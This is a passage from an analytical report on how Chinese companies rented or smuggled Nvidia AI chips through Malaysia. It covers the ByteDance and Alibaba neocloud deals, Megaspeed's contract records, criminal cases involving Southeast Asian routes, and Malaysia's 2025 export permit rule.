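ByteDance has used entire data centre buildings and also rented chips. In 2022 it helped launch the first phase of a data centre complex in Johor, with three buildings on more than 15 hectares. By October 2024 it planned to invest about US$2.13 billion in an AI hub in Malaysia, including US$320 million to expand its Johor facilities, according to The Diplomat.

ByteDance's largest known rental deal in Malaysia was with a neocloud called Aolani Cloud. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for 500 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Aolani would own and operate the cluster, worth about US$2.5 billion, and ByteDance would use it for research and development. Aivres, a manufacturer in California,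 would supply the servers. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and initial payments for the new cluster had reportedly gone through.

Nvidia had no objection, and a spokesperson said that the export rules "by design" allow companies to build and operate clouds outside controlled countries. ByteDance was not on the Entity List, the American blacklist that restricts supplies to named companies, and Aolani had no known Chinese parent. Tom's Hardware concludes that the arrangement was completely legal.

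That conclusion may be too confident. Nvidia's answer suits a cloud provider that buys chips for general use, but Aolani owned only about US$100 million of hardware and was preparing to buy 25 times as much, with ByteDance as the expected user. A server maker that knew this would have had reason to ask whether ByteDance was the real end user. The deal is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's cap. If ByteDance rented the whole cluster, it would account for at least 96% of Aolani's hardware by value, assuming Aolani bought nothing else. Aolani may have expected other customers, or Nvidia may have measured the share differently or introduced the cap later.

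Alibaba's cloud division opened a data centre in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local companies. In June 2026 it unveiled two more in Johor, which made Malaysia the site of Alibaba's largest infrastructure presence in Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). Alibaba would have needed an American licence to buy restricted chips for these data centres. It was easier to rent computing power on such chips from a neocloud, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary signed large contracts to do so with a company called Megaspeed.

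### Evidence that companies trained models in Malaysia

A Chinese company might rent chips in Malaysia just to run finished models that answer users' requests. American officials worry more about training, because a company can train a model abroad and then use it anywhere, including in China. Huang and Lin give the most detailed public account of a company doing this.

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the Journal does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight per server, that would be about 2,400 chips. The engineers loaded the data and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

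The company carried the drives by hand because it expected an internet transfer to take months. This is plausible for a slow international connection, since 80 terabytes would take about 74 days at 100 megabits a second. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad.

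The developer had first used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors checked end users more closely, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The two companies thought this might attract less scrutiny. The engineers had carried drives in one piece of luggage the year before, but this time they split them among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs.

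The Journal's account relies largely on anonymous people involved in the trips, although it also cites the corporate registration. It does not show that the data centre was in Johor or how common such trips were. It is still strong evidence of training, because a company that only wanted to serve a finished model would have no reason to bring in 80 terabytes of data and take home new parameters. A company with a faster connection or a smaller dataset could train a model remotely without anyone crossing a border.

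### Megaspeed's contracts

Megaspeed is the best-documented neocloud in this business. Alice Huang founded it in Singapore in 2023. It won Nvidia's approval within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. In November 2026 the company was at the centre of a scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign for 11 days, and the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

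Reuters then reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record about US$13.3 billion in deals for computing services, servers, data centre space and loans, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The companies in these approvals closely match the rental chain. Alibaba's Singapore company Apex Enterprise Solutions is the main customer, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix buys the servers, and YTL and other landlords provide the space.

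The records show two refundable deposits from the customer, Apex, in March 2025. One was US$2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, and the other was US$1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both were part of amendments to an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. In late 2024, monthly agreements for computing services had been worth only about US$14 million to US$16 million each. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a second Reuters report, published by AsiaOne, describes the US$1.52 billion as an order instead of a deposit.

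Speedmatrix placed its largest orders with Aivres, the server manufacturer that was also to supply Aolani. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023.

| Hardware ordered from Aivres | Units | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 Blackwell modules | 249 | US$804m | US$3.2m |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | US$578m | US$245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | US$547m | US$243,000 |
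| H100 servers | 1,088 | US$265m | US$244,000 |
| H200 servers | 818 | US$199m | US$243,000 |

Speedmatrix also ordered US$136 million of components for the GB300 modules, bringing the total to about US$2.5 billion. If each H100 and H200 server held eight chips and each GB300 module was a rack of 72, these orders covered about 70,000 chips.

Some of Speedmatrix's purchases closely match the Apex contracts, which suggests that it bought to order. Reuters lists a US$1.1 billion Apex agreement for 44,820 petaflops of extra computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) That capacity equals exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 modules that Speedmatrix had ordered in July 2025, which is what a rack of 72 such chips can deliver on 16-bit numbers. Another Apex agreement, worth US$445 million, covers 2,248 modules, the same number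 as one of the H200 server orders.

These matches are circumstantial, but two coincidences of this kind seem unlikely. The matches suggest that Speedmatrix was buying particular machines for a customer whose ultimate parent was in China. Rentals to such customers were the most likely to have needed a licence under the older American rules. But the GB300 order dates from the year when exporters had reason to doubt that the headquarters requirement was still in force.

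Apex's deposits came to about US$3.45 million per system, while Speedmatrix was paying US$3.2 million for a GB300 module, or US$3.8 million with the extra components. If the systems were similar, Apex was advancing most of the hardware's cost. A tenant that does this bears much of the financial risk of ownership, even though the neocloud's name is on the invoice.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites corporate records showing that Speedmatrix pledged specified IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. In May that year, Culper Research, an American short-seller, had alleged that Alibaba might have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's share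 price fell, so its allegation needed independent support. The pledge and the deposits provide some, though a large customer might reasonably ask any young supplier for security.

Megaspeed's records show a May 2025 agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity over seven years. The agreement was worth US$897 million, or about US$111 per kilowatt a month, and required a US$300 million bank guarantee. GDS reported US$135 per kilowatt a month from its international customers in mid-2024, including income from power. Megaspeed was therefore apparently paying an ordinary price for colocation, not the much higher price of renting computing power.

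The records include leases with landlords other than YTL: US$122 million with Bridge Data Centres, US$66 million with GDS and US$53 million with Brightray Science. They also include a proposed US$781 million deal with Computility Technology for a 100-megawatt site.

### What the records leave open

The US$13.3 billion total includes loans, amendments, deposits and overlapping deals, so it is neither Megaspeed's revenue nor the value of the chips it received. If Speedmatrix bought the GB300 modules for Apex, the same machines appear in the US$804 million order, the US$136 million order for components and the US$1.1 billion customer contract. One set of hardware would then account for about US$2 billion of the total. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies also had about US$300 million of cloud agreements with each other.

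Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed, who ultimately used the computing power or whether anyone obtained the American licences that some deals may have required. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the documents do not show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely. They also contain no evidence that hardware reached China, so they do not support the allegations that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

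The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Alibaba called the newspaper's reporting "groundless", according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if the Times is right, Apex could have used the computing power for Alibaba's own models, its Southeast Asian shopping business or its own cloud customers.

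### How the companies replied

Megaspeed did not respond to Reuters' questions about the records. It had earlier denied wrongdoing, saying it complied with all applicable laws, including American export controls. It also said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Alibaba did not respond either, but it has said that Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

YTL Power, the YTL company that runs the data centres, called reports linking it to the controversy "completely untrue" in a statement on 20 November 2026. According to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026), the company said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity to several global customers, including large American cloud companies, and had complied with Malaysian law and American trade controls. The Star's *YTL Power denies links to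 Nvidia controversy* (2026) adds that the company called the reports "speculative and unsubstantiated".

YTL denied helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers, which is compatible with having leased 96 megawatts to a neocloud whose main customer was Chinese. The colocation price supports YTL's description of its role, and a landlord in that position could easily not know who was logging in to its tenant's servers. But it would know that one tenant had signed for 96 megawatts, and it could have asked what the tenant planned to use the capacity for.

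Nvidia had defended Megaspeed in December 2025. In Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), a spokesperson said that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly, found the chips where they were supposed to be and seen "no evidence of diversion". Site visits are a reasonable way to check for smuggling, though they only confirm where the chips are that day, and a poor way to check rentals, because the chips stay in place wherever the user is. A year later Nvidia was more cautious, telling Reuters that it was cooperating with congressional investigations, was completing its due diligence on Aivres and did not plan to sell to that company.

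### Why Malaysia did not know who the users were

Teoh reports that Malaysian rules did not require data centres to reveal their end users. Companies also did not need a licence to import AI chips. Malaysia's trade controls applied to goods crossing its borders, but when a company rents chips, the chips stay in the country while data moves in and out.

In June 2025, after the Journal's story about the hard drives, the trade ministry, MITI, said that Malaysian law did not class servers with AI chips as controlled goods and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It added that circumventing export controls was illegal and that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). If no Malaysian rule covered a Chinese company's use of a server in Malaysia, the ministry had little to find unless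 someone had lied to customs or a company registrar.

The July 2025 permit rule did not change this, since it applied to chips leaving or passing through Malaysia. MITI said in November 2026 that Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought in its own servers and chips, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, as part of what the ministry called regular monitoring.

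The government could therefore use customs declarations to see what hardware a company had imported, and site visits to check whether the racks were still there. But officials could not learn from either who was logging in, from which country or for what purpose. Without that information, they could not test the industry's estimate that half of capacity served the Chinese market. They also could not determine whether a particular cluster was training a model or serving videos, or whether its user had links to the Chinese military.

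On 10 November 2026 the minister, Johari Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". The lack of evidence is less reassuring because Malaysia had no routine way of collecting evidence about remote use, so it could be expected to have none whatever Speedmatrix's customers were doing.

Malaysia had a commercial reason not to ask who its data centres' clients really were. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, said in 2024 that Johor wanted to appeal to both sides of the US-China trade war. Gao warned in 2025 that Washington might demand the real identities and ultimate owners of data centre clients, and that this could badly hurt the profits of Malaysia's new data centres. A Malaysian rule requiring such disclosure could have driven away the same clients.

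A simple disclosure rule might not have revealed much anyway. Speedmatrix could truthfully have named Apex, a Singapore company, and the data centre in the Journal's story could have named a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors. Malaysia would have needed to ask who ultimately owned the customer and who was actually using the chips, then check the answers against contracts and login records. Nvidia already required some customer information from its cloud partners, so it probably knew more about who was renting AI chips in Johor than the Malaysian government did.

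## Smuggling cases that ran through Malaysia and Singapore

Washington also complains that some of the hardware itself ends up in China. The public evidence is mainly six criminal cases involving routes through Southeast Asia and a Bloomberg investigation into a Shanghai data centre. In most of the cases, prosecutors allege that sellers lied about who would use the hardware and sent it on through a third country.

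| Case | Charges | Alleged route | Value | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Fraud | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | US$390m | Charged; court adjourned the case |
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Export control violations | US to China via Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | Export control violations, smuggling, money laundering | US to China via Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips delivered | Charged |
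| Supermicro, March 2026 | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggle and defraud the US | US to China via Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | US$2.5bn bought, at least US$510m of it diverted in a few weeks | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one a fugitive when charged |
| Thai route, March 2026 | Conspiracy to smuggle and break export controls | US to China via Thailand | Millions of dollars | Charged |
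| Earthmade, October 2026 | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | US to China via Malaysia and Singapore | Over US$300m | Charged |

### The Singapore fraud case

On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud. Prosecutors said the men had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. K. Shanmugam, then the minister for law and home affairs, told reporters that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The servers were worth about US$390 million. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

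Shanmugam also said that Singapore did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The charges did not depend on the destination, because lying to a supplier can be fraud wherever the goods end up. A conviction would show that the men deceived Dell or Supermicro, but not necessarily that any chips reached China. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025, and there is no known verdict.

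### Three American cases with a Malaysian leg

The Los Angeles case covers the longest period. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California over restricted Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying where chips are, reports that the alleged shipments began in October 2022, the month the American controls began, and continued until July 2025. Prosecutors valued the shipments at tens of millions of dollars.

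The Florida case is smaller, but prosecutors gave unusually exact quantities. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four planned exports through Malaysia and Thailand by four people living in the United States. Two delivered 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. The defendants allegedly received more than US$3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme, which prosecutors say lasted from September 2023 to November 2025.

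The third case involves far more money and has the best-documented link to Malaysia. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian server business EarthMade Computer. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says the charges concern more than US$300 million of servers. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) adds that two shipping companies based in Malaysia allegedly paid EarthMade more than US$176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies do not normally pay a server seller such sums, so prosecutors will presumably argue that the money came from buyers in China.

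In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about US$7.6 million and arranged their shipment to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say an accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The date of that conversation and the official's response are not public. If the servers left Malaysia before the permit rule of July 2025, the official may have found no Malaysian offence to pursue.

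Kovar dates the alleged Earthmade scheme to 2023 and 2024, but Rajaraman and colleagues list the RTX 5090 gaming chip among the hardware, and Nvidia released that chip only in January 2025. Either the sales continued for longer or the list is wrong. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but prosecutors do not need to prove that to win an export control case, because supplying any buyer in China without a required licence is illegal.

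Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the Los Angeles and Earthmade routes from shipping and payment records, months or years after the goods had moved.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were really for customers in China. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company and on to China.

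That company bought about US$2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often give this as the value of the smuggling, but the department does not say that all of those servers went to China. The firmest figure for diversion is at least US$510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount was probably higher, because the department says the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers to China.

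The department also does not name the Southeast Asian country. The case is important evidence of smuggling through the region, but this account alone does not show that it involved Malaysia. It is unclear what first made investigators suspicious. Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection.

In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is the strongest proof in any of the six cases, but it settles only his own guilt. Liaw denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, Patel (2026) reports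 in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Prosecutors announced another case that month, alleging that three people tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says the defendants "sought" the chips, so the value may refer to chips ordered rather than delivered.

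### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The site has ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, the neocloud that had arranged computing deals worth billions of dollars with an Alibaba subsidiary. Selling Blackwell chips to China has always required an American licence.

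Bloomberg's evidence came from loan documents. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries the report, describes two loans:

- Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (US$14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Its collateral included a GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, and the filings from November 2026 gave the rack's serial number.
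- Shanghai Kezhan, which has a parent company in Tokyo, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Its documents described a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips.

*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kezhan also listed 32 servers with the older H200 chip. Reuters had reported days earlier that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to US$270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it registered at the same site, to secure financing. If these figures are right, the rack was a small part of a large installation. The size of Shuoyao's loan also suggests a larger installation. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered similar racks for about US$3.2 million each, so Shuoyao probably pledged other equipment too, unless prices in China were several times higher.

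Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. On 30 November Gigabyte said it had matched the number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. According to a more cautious report from the news agency AFP, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), Gigabyte is still investigating whether the rack it shipped is the one found in Shanghai.

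The caution is reasonable, because a borrower could have listed the rack's serial number in a loan file and pledged the rack without having it. But it would need access to the rack or its paperwork to use a genuine serial number from Malaysia, so even a false pledge would suggest some connection with the shipment. The simplest explanation is that the rack went from Malaysia to China.

It is less clear whether Megaspeed was involved. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Trade records that Reuters reviewed show that a Gigabyte unit supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, but this does not establish who the Malaysian buyer was. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025, before the rack shipped. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

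Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reported on 13 November that Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, was already checking whether companies had lawfully re-exported any chips they had brought into the country. The Gigabyte shipment gave the ministry a specific machine to look for. Malaysia had required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, so anyone who sent the rack to Shanghai without one would have broken Malaysian as well as American law. Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company.

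### Nvidia's statements on diversion

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion and argued that the newest systems were too big to smuggle. The Business Times notes that a GB300 rack stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A rack that size is hard to smuggle by hand, but freight companies move heavier machines every day.

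Huang's denial looks less credible now. According to American prosecutors, smugglers sent at least US$510 million of Supermicro servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, within weeks of his remark. Huang may not have known about this, but he had denied that there was evidence of diversion anywhere, and Reuters had already reported in April 2024 that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Reuters could not rule out that the resellers had bought that equipment before the rules tightened in late 2023. Blackwell chips came out later, so resellers could not have bought them before the rules tightened.

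In December 2025, Nvidia said only that its visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no diversion. The Shanghai report does not directly contradict this, because nobody has shown that the Blackwell rack came from Megaspeed. But it makes the visits less reassuring, because the rack apparently left Malaysia for a site tied to Megaspeed's founder around the time Nvidia was vouching for the company.

By then Nvidia had little basis for a general denial. Patel summarises its position as having no visibility into diversion once hardware leaves authorised channels. A statement from Nvidia that it had seen no diversion would therefore be weak evidence that none took place. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia emphasised compliance instead and called unlawful diversion "a losing proposition".

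American law gives Nvidia and the server makers limited reason to investigate resales. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a manufacturer is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert the chips. Companies may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, and they must ask questions when they see warning signs. But many chips pass through a distributor and then one of numerous small resellers, so a manufacturer can honestly lose track of them. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, but such promises mainly help establish blame afterwards.

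### How many chips reached China?

Hardware worth US$510 million in the Supermicro case and US$300 million in the Earthmade case allegedly reached China. If the allegations are true, the total of about US$810 million is a rough minimum, and it excludes the smaller Los Angeles and Florida shipments. The 27 servers in the Earthmade case cost about US$281,000 each, and Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was paying about US$245,000 for each H100 server. At those prices, and with eight chips per server, US$810 million would buy about 23,000 to 26,000 chips. The real number could be quite different because the shipments included several kinds of hardware.

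Estimates of the whole trade are much higher. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a Financial Times estimate that US$1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. The newspaper based its estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. At the same server prices, this would be about 28,000 to 33,000 chips, or perhaps 120,000 a year if the pace continued. Buyers in China probably paid more, in which case US$1 billion would represent fewer chips.

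Erich Grunewald, the co-author of the verification paper, had made a broader estimate with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in June 2025. They thought smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to start from the deals, advertisements and shipments that come to light and then judge how many they have missed.

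The similarity between the annual figures of 120,000 and 140,000 may be a coincidence, since one extrapolates from three months of 2025 and the other is the middle of a very wide range for 2024. The totals cannot be added to those in the criminal cases. The Financial Times estimate covers a period that overlaps with the main Supermicro shipments, so the same servers may appear in both. If they do, one buyer accounted for about half of the US$1 billion in a few weeks, which suggests the total may be too low.

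The prosecutions therefore probably cover only a fraction of the smuggling, though the size of that fraction is very uncertain. If the low end of Grunewald and Fist's range is correct, prosecutors have already found a large part of the trade. If the middle of the range is correct, all their cases over several years add up to well under a fifth of a single year's smuggling.

### How much of it went through Malaysia?

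Malaysia was on the route in four of the six criminal cases (Singapore, Los Angeles, Florida and Earthmade), or five of seven if the Shanghai rack is included. These counts cover only cases with a Southeast Asian route. American prosecutors have also brought chip cases with no known Malaysian link, so Malaysia's share of all known smuggling is lower.

Malaysia's share by value depends almost entirely on the Supermicro case. The Singapore and Earthmade cases come to about US$690 million, which is about a fifth of the total if the Supermicro case counts as US$2.5 billion and nearly three-fifths if it counts as US$510 million. If the unnamed Southeast Asian country in the Supermicro case is Malaysia, the share is close to 100% on either measure. The evidence supports calling Malaysia a frequent transit country, but not estimating its share of the trade.

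The strength of the evidence also varies. Sun has admitted his part in the Supermicro scheme, which has no confirmed route through Malaysia. The four cases that name Malaysia rest on charges, and in the Singapore case prosecutors have not established where the servers went. The Shanghai rack has led to no public charges, but a serial number and the manufacturer's shipping records support the account, which makes it better documented than some of the allegations in court.

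None of the six criminal cases began after July 2025, when Malaysia introduced its permit rule. The Florida conspiracy allegedly continued until November 2025, but it had started more than two years earlier. The Shanghai rack is the only publicly known shipment that went to Malaysia after the rule was introduced and then, apparently, on to China.

The lack of newer prosecutions is weak evidence that the permit rule worked. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro case ten months after the largest known shipments, and they arrested Lui about two years after the last Malaysian payment. On that timetable, smuggling that began in late 2025 might not lead to an arrest until 2027.

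## The first American requests and Malaysia's permit rule, January to July 2025

Malaysia had no specific control on exports of AI chips when American officials began pressing it over smuggling in early 2025. It introduced a permit rule on 14 July 2025, 112 days after its trade minister described the American request in a newspaper interview. The rule's legal text is much narrower than the accompanying announcement. Neither covers chips that enter Malaysia or stay there.

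### DeepSeek and the request of March 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant that it said cost a fraction of what American models did. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's store, and American technology shares had lost about US$1 trillion. By the end of the month the US Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used chips that were illegal to ship to China, Reuters reported in *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* (2025). Its source said that organised smuggling routes to China started in countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

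No public evidence linked DeepSeek's chips to Malaysia. DeepSeek said it had used the H800, which it could have bought legally in 2023, and Reuters could not determine whether it also had restricted chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said some of DeepSeek's chips seemed very likely to have been smuggled, but he runs a competitor and wanted tighter controls. DeepSeek's success made smuggling a more urgent issue in Washington, and Malaysia was already a suspected route.

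Singapore brought fraud charges on 27 February over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. In late March Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment involving Nvidia chips. The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025) reported that American officials wanted to be sure that servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Reuters' *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports* dates the interview to Sunday 23 March, while Fortune (2025) dates it to Monday 24 March.

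Zafrul said he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation of data centres. This may be the Data Centre Task Force that has vetted new projects since February 2025. He warned that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not", because chips pass through chipmakers, server makers, distributors and buyers before anyone switches them on.

American officials believed that the US$390 million of servers in the Singapore case had passed through Malaysia to China. Zafrul said in March 2025 that the investigation had found no evidence that they ever reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. A week earlier, his ministry, MITI, had told The Star's business section that nobody had breached the Strategic Trade Act, because AI chips were not on the Strategic Items List. It was still checking whether anyone had broken other laws.

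### The Huawei announcement and its withdrawal

The US government also cared about which chips Malaysia bought. On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said in a speech that Malaysia would be the first country to run servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. In her prepared remarks, she promised 3,000 units by 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). Developing Telecoms reports that the first cloud, run by the Malaysian company Skyvast, started with eight Ascend chips.

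The speech was awkwardly timed because the Commerce Department had recently warned companies that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, then removed those words during a dispute with Beijing, as The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025) recounts. On Tuesday David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the full Chinese stack is here", meaning that a country could now get its chips, servers and models from China. He treated the speech as support for scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, on the grounds that limits on American chips would push countries such as Malaysia towards Huawei.

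Shortly after Sacks's post, the communications ministry withdrew Teo's remarks without explanation. On 21 May MITI called the project a private initiative that was not part of any agreement between governments or any national technology programme, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, Fortune reported.

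The government withdrew its endorsement, but MITI did not order Skyvast to stop, and its statement left the company free to continue. The order of events suggests that Sacks's post prompted the withdrawal, although the ministry may also have found that Teo had promised more than anyone had agreed to. The government disowned the speech in about a day, but that is a poor guide to how quickly it could build an export control, which requires legal powers, forms, customs checks and officials to run them.

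### The draft American rule and the tariff talks

On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop chips reaching China through the two countries. The draft would also have formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It would have let companies based in the United States and some friendly countries keep shipping without a licence for a few months, and it included exemptions to protect supply chains. The department had not finalised the rule.

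The draft rule was a much more serious threat to Malaysia than a request for monitoring, because a licence requirement would have let American officials delay or refuse the hardware that Johor's new data centres needed. The draft did not become final that summer.

Malaysia was negotiating tariffs with Washington in the same weeks. On 7 July Trump announced a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, one percentage point above the rate he had set in April and then suspended. It was to take effect on 1 August, so Malaysia had until then to negotiate a lower rate.

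MITI announced its permit rule on 14 July, ten days after the report of the draft and a week after the tariff announcement. Its statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), mentioned neither. It said the measure would "close regulatory gaps" and advised companies to meet their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties that one country imposes on foreigners for dealing with its targets. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) described the rule as a sign that the government wanted to stop diversion to China.

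Some of the preparation for MITI's rule began more than ten days before the announcement, although the timing is consistent with an attempt to head off the American rule. MITI had invited companies to a consultation on 13 January 2025 about amending the Strategic Trade Act, before DeepSeek's assistant came out. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* reports 33 proposed amendments and five new provisions, which MITI hoped to bring into force on 1 January 2026. The ministry also had a legal template for the chip rule, which it had used for ball bearings in December 2024. American pressure probably explains why AI chips came next and why the rule took effect on the day MITI announced it.

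### How the Strategic Trade Act works

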